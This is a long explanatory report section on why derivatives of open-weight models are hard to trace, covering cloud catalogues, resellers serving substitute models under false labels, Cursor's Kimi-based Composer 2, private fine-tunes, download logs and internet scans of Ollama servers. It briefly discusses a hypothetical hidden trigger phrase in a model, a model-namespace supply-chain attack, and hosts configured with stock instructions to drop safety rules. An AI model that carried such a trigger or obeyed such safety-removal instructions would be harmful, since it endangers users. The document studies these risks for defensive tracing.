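Each cloud company that hosts an open model sets its own end date for it, and one catalogue can list two copies of the same model. Microsoft's June schedule listed one copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 sold by Microsoft itself, due to close on 13 July, and another from Fireworks, a specialist host, due to close on 1 July. AWS also sells DeepSeek-V3.1. If DeepSeek found a flaw in the model, it would have to contact all three companies, and removing the weights from Hugging Face would not switch off copies already running on their servers.

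Catalogues can also keep offering a model after its original author has gone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, found several such models in each of the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, as it was then called. The models came from Hugging Face, and customers could still deploy them even though their authors' accounts there no longer existed. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, had the same problem.

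They treated this mainly as a security risk, because a model's name alone doesn't guarantee that customers will get the model they expect. It also makes derivatives harder to trace, because once the author's account is gone, someone using the hub's family tree would miss a model that cloud customers can still deploy. The study shows that the problem existed at two large companies but not how common it was, since it doesn't give the total number of such models or how many customers used them.

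Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose source has disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks new deployments. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also describes the scans, but neither it nor Unit 42's report mentions a similar change at Microsoft.

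Google's scan, as described, would catch a flawed model only if its author had also left the hub. It would miss a model whose author stayed and posted a warning on its page. To catch those models, a cloud company would also have to check the pages for warnings, or rely on developers to report flaws.

### The bank's version of B

The bank used the cloud's own fine-tuning service, so the cloud company can include the bank's model in a list of derivatives made there. The search has to include copies of fine-tunes, which Microsoft says Azure customers can train further and deploy independently. B's developer can't produce this list itself. To find every marketplace derivative of B, the developer would need an answer from each cloud company that offers the model, and those answers could still leave out customers who had loaded B's weights onto rented machines themselves.

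The cloud company can contact the bank through the address on its account. The developer might also be able to contact the bank directly if the marketplace shares contact details, as Microsoft's may. Otherwise, the developer has to ask the cloud company to forward the warning.

The cloud company can stop the bank's model, and the bank can delete it. The developer's influence depends on how B got into the catalogue. If the developer sells B there, it can ask for B's withdrawal, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it should state that the request includes customers' fine-tunes. If the cloud company downloaded the published weights, the developer may have no sales agreement to rely on and can only ask for help.

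To repair the model, the developer would have to correct B, the cloud company would have to add the new version to its catalogue, and the bank would have to run its training again and test the result. The bank may also have to check its current model for the flaw. AWS describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", with exceptions for detecting abuse, so its staff might not be free to try the phrase on a customer's private model. They could send the bank the phrase and ask it to run the test.

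## Inference providers and the models behind an endpoint

The travel site in the table has no copy of B. It sends its customers' questions to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. The network address where a running model answers requests is called its endpoint. The bank chose B from the catalogue of a company it already dealt with, but the travel site may have bought access through a middleman. In that case, it may not know which company runs the model or whether the model is B.

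### One request from product to weights

Suppose a visitor asks the site's chat assistant, Trip Helper, about a refund for a cancelled flight. The site's server adds its own instructions and the name of a model, then sends the request to a router. The router picks the cheapest or least busy provider, changes the model's name to the one that provider uses, and forwards the request. The provider looks up the name, finds the machines that have the matching weights loaded, and runs the model. The answer returns by the same route, with a field for the model's name.

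Each company on the route can change that field. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects each connection separately, so a middleman has to decrypt a request before forwarding it. It can then edit the request, choose another model and put any name it likes in the reply. If a request passes through several middlemen, the travel site may notice a bad answer but not know which middleman caused it.

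| Step | Name the model has there | Who can link that name to B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Trip Helper | The travel site, if it knows what it ordered |
| Router or reseller | A catalogue name, such as "B" | The router or reseller, if it knows what its provider runs |
| Provider | An internal identifier | The provider |
| Weights | A file name, chosen by whoever saved the file | The provider, or the customer who uploaded the file |

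Connecting Trip Helper to B's weights requires records from all of these companies. B's developer has none of these records if the provider downloaded the published weights.

A reseller buys access through its own account and sells it to others, which makes it harder to connect a model to the sites that use it. The provider sees one customer even if the reseller supplies a hundred travel sites.

### Public endpoints, private deployments and new names

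Many providers run popular open models at public endpoints and list them by name. Like a cloud company's catalogue, these lists show who offers B but not who uses it.

A provider can also run a customer's own version of a model at an endpoint that only that customer can use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, describes such private deployments at Airbnb. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US company's servers, and its assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba cannot learn of these derivatives through a contract. The public knew that Airbnb used Qwen in some form because its chief executive had called the model "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's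 *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. An outsider could ask Airbnb about its models on the basis of that remark, but could not list them from it.

Finally, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) warn that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, one of the companies they examined, had sold a private deployment under a new name.

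### Composer 2

Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its AI coding program, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post described the model as "frontier-level" and gave prices and test scores, but did not name the model that Cursor had started from, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The post credited "continued pretraining", further training of an existing model on a large body of text, so a specialist could have guessed that Composer 2 was built on an existing model, but not which one.

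A developer with the username Fynn identified the base model within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and displays what passes through. One outgoing request contained the identifier accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. The identifier starts with the customer's account, followed by the base model, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The letters "rl" stand for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and 0317 may be a date, two days before the launch. Fynn wrote "At least rename the model ID" in a post that drew 2.6 million views.

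The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports instead that the base model came to light after Kimi employees examined Cursor's model themselves. Both accounts could be true, but VentureBeat's is more detailed.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, soon confirmed the connection and said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi and promised to do better with the next model. Moonshot said that Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks AI, an inference provider, under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had at first met the licence's attribution requirements.

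The figure of a quarter measures computing work, not how much of Kimi's behaviour Composer 2 inherited. Cursor's training began from Kimi's weights, so Composer 2 is a derivative whatever the share. The scores in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) suggest that the extra training changed some abilities much more than others. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Kimi 36.0. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi on that test, but Kimi scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it. Neither test would show whether a hidden trigger in Kimi had survived the extra training.

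Cursor has since been more open. Its technical report names Kimi K2.5 and the two other open models it considered as a base, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In the blog post *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanked the teams behind Kimi and Fireworks. When Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May, the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) reported the same day that the model used the same Kimi checkpoint and that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute. The model's name in Cursor's menu, cursor-composer-2-5, still did not mention Kimi.

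Cursor has not identified the additional training data for Composer 2.5 or the model that generated its practice tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Cursor has also announced a model that it is training from scratch, with no open base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor might drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

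### Who knew before the public did

Fireworks almost certainly knew Composer 2's base model before Fynn did. It ran the model for Cursor during reinforcement learning. After each training step, Cursor uploaded the changes to the weights, and Fireworks' servers downloaded them and rebuilt the current version. The model has about a trillion parameters, but each set of changes was only a few gigabytes. A server can rebuild a model from changes only if it already has the earlier weights, so Fireworks had a close derivative of Kimi on its machines throughout. The identifier included both the customer's account and the name of the base model.

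What Moonshot knew is less clear. Its statement came after the discovery, and the company would not necessarily have learned from a partnership with Fireworks which products used Kimi. If its employees had to examine Composer 2 to find out, as The Decoder reports, probably nobody had told them.

If a researcher had found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K2.5 on launch day, Cursor would have recognised the problem from a public warning, and Fireworks could have written to Cursor directly. But Cursor's users could not have known that the warning applied to them. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by The Decoder, Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers.

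Fynn's discovery depended on luck. Cursor runs on the user's computer, where the user can inspect its traffic, whereas Trip Helper's requests leave from the travel site's server, where visitors can't see them. The identifier also happened to contain the base model's name, which something like "model-7" would not have revealed. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for Composer 1.5, and it quickly did the same for Composer 2 after Fynn's post.

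The first Composer, released in October 2025, had no such leak. Willison (2025), a blogger and programmer, noticed that Cursor did not say in its description whether it had trained the model from scratch. Someone asked Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, whether the model was a fine-tune of an open model. Rush replied only that Cursor's main focus was reinforcement learning.

A method for enumerating the endpoints that run Kimi has to give an answer for every endpoint, including those that don't run it. Inspecting traffic gave an answer for one famous product because somebody was curious and the setup allowed it. The lack of a similar post about another coding tool is almost no evidence of what that tool runs.

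### How often resellers serve a different model

Cursor gave a new name to a model it was allowed to use, while some resellers appear to run a different model under a famous model's name.

The fullest evidence about which models inference providers run comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that get around regional restrictions and don't document where they send requests. Starting from papers at two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which relied on a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses and repeated the process until no new ones turned up. They found 17 resellers whose endpoints appeared in 187 research papers.

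The team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, A, E and H, and compared the answers with a reference collection of known models to find the closest match. Of the 24 endpoints, 45.83% matched a model other than the one on the label (five at A, two at E and four at H, or 11 in total). Another three matched the right model, but unusually poorly.

| Label on the endpoint | Reseller | Closest match |
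|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model |

Saving money would explain why a reseller might sell GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, but not why one would answer requests for GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5. Some of the mismatches may be mistakes in routing or in the test. The team tried the test on six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. Errors at those rates would not produce 11 mismatches out of 24. But the test can only identify models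 in its reference collection, so an endpoint matched to GLM-4-9B could be running a close relative of that model.

Customers might not notice a substitution. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of hard science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.61%, although it did much worse on competition mathematics. An endpoint can also match its label and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

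In a newer test, in 2026, Wu and colleagues examined 20 middlemen, or "relays", that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged the same and one charged more. For each model, the researchers used 25 questions that it could answer but cheaper models often could not. They asked the relay and the official service each question five times, and flagged the relay if its accuracy differed from the official service's by more than their statistical rules allowed.

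They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best. The worst relay answered 41% of the Claude questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service.

A relay flagged in this study may not have substituted another model, because adding instructions or changing a model's settings can also lower its accuracy. One flagged relay, which charged the official price, seemed to wrap each request in a coding assistant's instructions. It reported about 59,500 more input tokens (pieces of text) than the official service did for the same requests.

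A provider can also pass the test while secretly substituting another model for some answers. In a simulation, the researchers replaced GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family. Their test always detected a complete replacement, but it detected the replacement of a quarter of the answers only 4% of the time.

The results also changed within weeks. After 11 to 18 days, Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. One of those two had passed easily at first, but in the second round it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The relay may have been sending some of its traffic to an older model.

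There is still no good estimate of how often resellers across the market substitute models. Zhang and colleagues examined three resellers closely and declined to generalise to the other 14. The later study did not sample relays at random, and it flagged them for more than substitution. Zhang and colleagues also excluded official endpoints and routers that disclose where they send requests, so their figure of 45.83% does not apply to those. But mislabelling is common enough among unofficial resellers that anyone searching for a flawed model should not trust the label.

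### False labels in a search for B

If the people searching for B's derivatives collect every endpoint with "B" in its name, some of those endpoints will run another model. Warning the customers of those endpoints wastes time, but testing the endpoints could do more harm. An investigator who sends the secret phrase to a reseller's "B" and gets a safe refusal could easily conclude that the reseller has fixed the flaw, when in fact another model answered. If the reseller sends only some requests to another model, the next visitor to Trip Helper could still reach the real B.

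The search will also miss endpoints that run B under another name. This error is more dangerous because the people using those endpoints get no warning and have no reason to look for one. By the end of 19 March, a complete list of products using Kimi K2.5 would have included Composer 2, but only insiders and Fynn could have added it. Similarly, a customer whose reseller supplies GLM-4-9B as "GPT-5" would ignore a warning about GLM-4-9B, and OpenAI would have no record of the endpoint because it isn't running OpenAI's model.

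A count of the endpoints that run model B can be correct even when the list of them is wrong, because labelling errors can cancel out. If ten of a hundred endpoints labelled B run something else, and ten endpoints with other labels run B, the total is still one hundred, but the list wrongly includes ten endpoints and omits ten others.

A label can also name the right model family but the wrong version. Two of the resellers appeared to answer requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a flaw affected only one of those versions, anyone relying on the label would be wrong about whether the endpoint had the flaw.

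### What providers could do with their records

A provider can avoid most of these errors on its own servers because it can identify a model from its weights instead of its label. For each deployment, it could record the customer's account, the base model, the dates the deployment ran and a checksum of the weights (a short code that changes if the file does). If a developer reported a flaw in B, the provider could search these records and warn the affected customers, much as a closed fine-tuning service could.

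A provider could easily identify which of its public endpoints run B, since it loaded those weights itself. A fine-tune that a customer uploads would be harder to identify because its checksum won't match B's. The provider would have to rely on the customer's word or examine the weights.

The warning goes straight to the travel site if the site buys directly from the provider, but a reseller in between would have to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and that four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote up the study. B's developer would also have no complete list of providers to contact.

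Wu and colleagues argue that a trustworthy service would need records that link what the customer requested to what the provider processed, and that separate the provider's output from changes made along the way. For example, a provider could digitally sign its answers so that a reseller could not alter the signed parts unnoticed. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a way to prove which model wrote an answer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Such tools could expose a reseller that sells GLM-4-9B as GPT-5. But they alone would not have exposed Composer 2's origins, because Composer 2 really did write the answers, and the proof would also have to cover the model's parent.

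Customers have reasons to object to a search of their deployments. Their choice of base model can be a trade secret. The Decoder wrote that Cursor most likely didn't disclose its use of Kimi because doing so would have meant conceding that it couldn't build a frontier model. A provider known for revealing such choices would lose business. Publishing the names of companies that run a flawed model would also give attackers a list of targets before anyone had fixed the flaw. Some customers may not want the provider to examine their weights.

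These objections to a public list are strong, but they apply much less to a private warning. Fireworks could have written to Cursor about a flaw in Kimi without revealing anything to outsiders. It could also have told Moonshot how many deployments were affected without naming the customers, though Moonshot would have had to trust that number or ask for an independent auditor to check it.

With confidentiality, the products' users would still depend on someone else deciding to tell them. Research can also leave users uninformed. Wu and colleagues anonymised all 20 relays, so customers of a flagged relay cannot learn from the paper that theirs was flagged.

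Repairs are also easier at a public endpoint. A provider can load a corrected B under the old name, and Trip Helper will use it from the next request without the travel site doing anything. The provider would need to record the date of the change, since the same name would refer to different models before and after it. Composer 2 would be harder to repair, because Cursor, like the bank, would have to repeat its training on the corrected base.

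## Private fine-tunes, and why nobody can list the derivatives of open weights

The hospital in the table downloaded B's published weights, trained them on old discharge notes and runs the result on its own servers, where doctors use it to draft letters. This model is a private fine-tune, meaning one that an organisation trains from open weights and doesn't publish. Unlike the insurer, the bank and the travel site, the hospital doesn't depend on an outside company whose records could connect it to B, so the only record of its model's origin is whatever its own staff wrote down.

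### From download to daily use

An engineer runs a command to download B's files from Hugging Face, which for most models doesn't require an account, and copies them to the hospital's internal storage, into a folder called, say, clinical-base-02. Training software loads the weights from that folder, adjusts them on several thousand discharge notes and saves the new weights in a second folder. The engineer names the new model DischargeWriter. A serving program, which keeps a model loaded and answers requests, then makes it available to the hospital's records system at an internal address.

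| Step | What someone outside the hospital could record |
|---|---|
| Downloading B | The hub logs a download, perhaps with an account name |
| Storing the files | Nothing |
| Training on discharge notes | Nothing, unless the hospital rents the machines |
| Renaming the result | Nothing |
| Daily use | Nothing, unless the server is open to the internet or its software sends usage reports |

Only the download has to involve another organisation, and that is the hub, not B's developer. The later steps would work the same way if the developer had gone out of business. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a downloaded model can stay in use even if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions.

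Renaming a model takes no skill, because the serving program finds the weights by their folder and doesn't check the model's name. Training software may record where it loaded the original weights from, but here it would record "clinical-base-02". If the engineer leaves without explaining that name, even the hospital may not realise that a warning about B applies to its own model.

### Copies of copies and separate adapters

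Within a year, the hospital may have copies of DischargeWriter on a test server, in backups and on a contractor's laptop. It may also give a copy to a partner clinic, which then runs a derivative of B and may never have heard of B.

The hospital may also have downloaded its copy of B from somewhere other than the developer's page. Many people get models from groups that have compressed them or converted them to another file format. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records and found that three such groups accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the most recent year of their data. Someone who looked only at downloads from B's original page would miss everyone who got B from one of these groups.

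Adapters are hard to trace for a different reason. Instead of retraining all of B, the hospital could keep one unchanged copy and train a small adapter for each department's work, such as discharge letters or radiology reports. The server loads B once and applies whichever adapter a request needs. An adapter file contains none of B's weights, so comparing the two would find no match. The accompanying file usually names the base model, but that name could again be clinical-base-02.

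If the hospital used adapters, it could replace its copy of B once for all departments. But it trained the adapters to work with the old weights, so it would have to test each one with the corrected B and might have to retrain some.

### What two House committees learned by asking

The most detailed public evidence of how companies use such models comes from the two House committees' investigation of Airbnb and Anysphere. The committees' Republican chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the results on 20 November 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

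The chairs make a national security case. They fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese AI as some carriers came to depend on Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs therefore have a reason to make Chinese models look widespread and hard to remove, though the companies would benefit from making them look easy to replace. The evidence is still useful for tracing derivatives, because it comes largely from the companies' own documents and answers, and an American or French open-weight model would be just as hard to trace.

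Bot Mutiny reported from the committees' findings that Airbnb has a customised Qwen model behind its assistant, which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and a fine-tuned model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Presumably neither is among the Qwen derivatives listed on Hugging Face, although both probably handle more work than most of the derivatives listed there.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its staff had tested, or at least downloaded, models from six or more Chinese developers. The company had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as use costing at least $5,000 in computing and serving. One of these models was embedded in a larger system and could take up to six months to replace. DoorDash said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

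Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer or had paid one. IANS notes that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology. An investigator who searched the accounts of Alibaba or Moonshot for American customers would not find the models that Airbnb and DoorDash had downloaded.

DoorDash's figure of 25 is not a count of derivatives, because a family such as Qwen includes many versions and sizes, and DoorDash could have several fine-tunes of each, or none. The $5,000 threshold also leaves out small models, which can run for a long time before they cost that much. A model that screens customer messages might fall below the threshold and still have a dangerous flaw. If someone found a flaw in one version of Qwen, DoorDash would have to search again for that version, including among models below the threshold.

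### Known to the operator

DoorDash could give this account because the models were its own. According to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees wrote to the company on 31 July. They published their findings 16 weeks later. A large company with competent engineers can evidently draw up at least a rough list of the models it runs.

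A private fine-tune can be known to its operator and still unknown to anyone who could warn all the operators. Before the investigation, DoorDash and Airbnb each knew which models they ran, but neither had any reason to know about the other's. Alibaba, the natural source of a warning about Qwen, may not have known about either company's models. The committees could combine the answers because they had picked three companies and asked them.

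All three companies had already left a public sign that they used Chinese models, though the committees may have had other reasons for choosing them. A developer had exposed the origins of Anysphere's Composer 2 a few weeks before the first letters went out in April. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen in public in October 2025 (The Wire China, *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025). DoorDash's AI research lab had posted on X that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 beat the Anthropic models it had used before and cost less (Quartz, 2026).

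The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee would have found it much harder to pick out a company whose executives and engineers said nothing. They describe their cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive" and concede in their report that much of the use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track. Their inquiry lasted seven months, and they could request documents from companies and receive classified briefings. A developer that wanted to warn the users of its model could do neither.

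### Why a complete list is out of reach

To list all of B's derivatives, someone would need a way to find every copy and a good reason to believe that none was missing. A closed fine-tuning service provides that reason because every fine-tune creates a job record. With published weights, anyone who has the files can copy them without asking the developer or leaving a record that others can search, and no company or government can see every machine that might hold a copy. Someone who had found ten thousand derivatives of B could not tell whether that was nearly all of them or only 1%.

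Open weights usually come with a licence, so copying them often requires legal permission. If the hospital breaks the licence's terms, the developer may be able to sue, provided it finds out, but DischargeWriter will keep working in the meantime.

Even if every operator can list its own models, as DoorDash more or less did, anyone combining those lists must first know whom to ask, and a complete list of operators is nearly as hard to get as a complete list of derivatives. A government could order all companies to report the models they use, and would probably get a very long list. But it would have to assume that companies that didn't reply had no models to report, it would have little power over operators abroad, and the partner clinic could honestly answer that it had never used B.

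The argument applies only once the weights have been in circulation for a while. In the first minutes after a release, a developer might conceivably speak to everyone who has downloaded them, perhaps a dozen people. Later, someone's list of derivatives might still happen to be complete, but nobody could know that it was.

The claim that nobody can list the derivatives of open weights would be false if some existing source covered every copy. The main candidates are download logs, sign-up forms, licence notices, usage reports and scans of the internet.

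### Download logs

Hugging Face's log is the most extensive. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, used its complete records from June 2020 to August 2025, which contain 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day, so the company can tell downloaders apart to some extent. In principle, it could email every account that had downloaded B. The hospital's engineer would get the message if they had logged in before downloading and still read mail at the account's address.

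The log is much better for measuring trends than for finding derivatives. Longpre and colleagues left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which cut the count from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of the downloads. This barely affects a study of market share, but someone who has to find every derivative would miss more than half of the models.

Many downloads don't correspond to a person using a model. Automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, repeatedly download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce such distortions, the researchers often counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, but they still call download figures "at best proxies for real usage".

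Even estimates of broad trends depend on the method. Longpre and colleagues put the Chinese share of downloads at 17.1% in the year to August 2025, while the House committees cite 41% for a more recent year. The two figures may not measure the same thing, though part of the difference is probably real growth. Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads, derivatives and other measures for about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

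The bigger problem in searching for B is that the log stops at the download, so it doesn't show that the hospital's single download led to DischargeWriter, its backups and the clinic's copy. A company can keep an internal mirror, a shared store from which all its staff fetch models, so that one download serves hundreds of projects. The log also has no entry for anyone who got B from another site or a colleague.

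### Sign-up forms and licence notices

Some developers gate their models, which means people must accept conditions, and sometimes also share information about themselves, before they can download the weights. Gating gives the developer a list of people who asked for the weights, which an ordinary public release does not. If B's developer had required people to share their information, it could write to the hospital's engineer without Hugging Face's help.

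Few downloads involve such a form. In the 2025 data that Longpre and colleagues examined, models that asked users to share information accounted for 1.2% of downloads, and those that asked them only to accept conditions accounted for another 2.4%. Some of these models are important, though, including Meta's Llama series.

People can also get a model without filling in its sign-up form. Someone who has filled it in can compress the model and upload the result elsewhere, and people who download that version may never see the form. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, offers Llama through its own library without Meta's form on Hugging Face. A completed form also doesn't record what someone later did with the model. An engineer could give a hospital's name and an honest purpose, such as "evaluation", a year before anyone there thought of building DischargeWriter.

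Licences can require people to name the base model in anything they build from it. Unlike a download record, this notice appears on the finished product, where users and journalists can read it. But most licences don't require one. Longpre and colleagues found that licences they classed as requiring attribution covered 3.0% of downloads in 2025, while models with no documented licence made up 31.2%.

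The duty is also easy to neglect, as the dispute over whether Composer 2 had properly credited Kimi shows. It may not apply to the hospital, since many licences impose their conditions when a model or product is distributed, and the hospital does not distribute DischargeWriter.

Some developers are adding licence terms that could help them learn more about who uses their models. According to the House committees' report, some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A company that complied would have to identify itself to the developer. Hospitals and small firms would presumably be too small to be covered, and the new terms would not apply to models already downloaded under older licences.

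### Usage reports from serving software

The program that serves a model could send regular reports to the program's makers, with details such as the type of model and the hardware it runs on. These reports, known as telemetry, would show whether a copy is in use, which none of the previous sources do. They would cover DischargeWriter, which runs every day, but not a model that someone downloaded and forgot.

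But the reports would go to the makers of the serving program, so B's developer would need their cooperation. The reports might also give little more than a model's architecture (its general design), which thousands of unrelated models can share. Many organizations would object to more detailed reports. A hospital, for example, has good reasons to stop software that handles patients' notes from sending anything out, and an administrator can block such reports.

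Some operators have no internet connection, so neither usage reports nor scans can cover the models they run. According to IANS, the House committees found a Chinese military project that was to use models from four Chinese developers on such an isolated network.

In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, contrasts published weights with hosted services, where the provider can watch for abuse and cut off a user. It writes that published weights end up in systems that "the releasing lab will never observe".

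### What 293 days of scanning found

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, looked for some of those systems from the outside by searching for computers running Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Anyone can then get a list of the models on that server.

Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines that answered at an internet address) in 130 countries. Most of these hosts came and went. About 36% appeared only once, and together they made up less than 1% of the observations. A core of about 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Except for this core, a list of derivatives compiled from one day's scan would therefore quickly go out of date.

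The models were much less varied than the places where people ran them. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or the days on which each host appeared. Llama and Qwen2 were both running on 40,694 hosts. So a flaw in one of these families could affect tens of thousands of exposed machines. Llama's lead also suggests that a sign-up form on one site does little to limit where a model ends up.

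A model's family name does not always show its ancestry. Other developers have built models to Llama's design without using Meta's weights, and software can label these models "llama" because they run in the same way. The ranking shows fairly well which designs are popular, but someone searching for derivatives of a particular Llama release would have to examine each model more closely.

Most of the copies were probably not the files the developers first released. Of the storage formats the scans identified, 72% used 4 bits per weight and 19% used 16. Somebody had usually compressed the model, so its checksum would not match that of the developer's 16-bit file.

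The owner of a host can also be hard to identify. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. The rest often belonged to the networks of telecoms companies that sell home internet connections. Only the telecoms company would know which customer had the address, so it would have to agree to forward a warning.

The operators of at least 201 hosts had given the model a standard set of instructions to drop its safety rules, so they might ignore a repair that made it refuse more. But more than 48% of hosts reported that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other programs. On those machines, a flaw could lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text.

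### How many of the hosts were real

An earlier study by one of the partners, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), shows how much the totals depend on what researchers count. On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. More than half were in one of Amazon's networks, and most of those offered 49 or more different services each. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that security teams set up to attract attackers. Removing every host with more than 45 services left about 10,600.

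This is compatible with the total of 175,108 over 293 days, since so many of the hosts in the longer study appeared only briefly. But SentinelLABS does not describe a similar filter, so its total may include decoys. It may also count some machines more than once, because home internet connections often change address. The core of 23,000 is probably a better estimate of how many servers people left open for long periods, although decoys can also stay online for months.

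Censys also found more than a quarter of the hosts on ports other than Ollama's usual one. (A port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections.) A scan of only the usual port would have missed them.

Censys then sent each of the 10,600 hosts two harmless questions, one about the model's purpose and one about its instructions. About 1,500 answered at least one. An investigator who had B's secret phrase could send it to hosts in the same way, but if this result is typical, most would not answer, and their owners might object to being tested by a stranger. A model's description of itself is not much help either. One Ollama server replied that it was ChatGPT, built on the GPT-4 architecture, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights.

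All of these hosts were open to the internet. Ollama is closed to it by default, and a competent hospital would keep DischargeWriter behind a firewall, so the scans mostly found machines whose owners had made a mistake or didn't mind strangers using them. The scans also covered only one of many serving programs. They can't be used to estimate the number of closed servers, which could be twice the number of open ones or a thousand times as many.

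### Whether statistics could fill the gap

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake without counting them all by marking some, releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If they mark 100 fish and 10 of the 50 in the second batch carry marks, the lake holds about 100 × 50 ÷ 10 = 500 fish. One could try to estimate the number of B's derivatives in the same way, from the overlap between the accounts in a download log and the hosts in a scan.

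This would be difficult, because a username and an internet address are rarely enough to show that they belong to the same person. The method also assumes that each derivative has a fair chance of appearing in either source. DischargeWriter has no chance of appearing in a scan, and the clinic's copy appears in neither source. The estimate would therefore leave out the derivatives that are hardest to find. Even an accurate total would be only a count, so nobody could use it to locate the hospital.

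### What operators can do for themselves

Supporters of open weights reply that the developer doesn't need a list if operators can look after their own models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives the ability to inspect and modify models, data privacy, security and control over implementation among the reasons organisations choose open weights.

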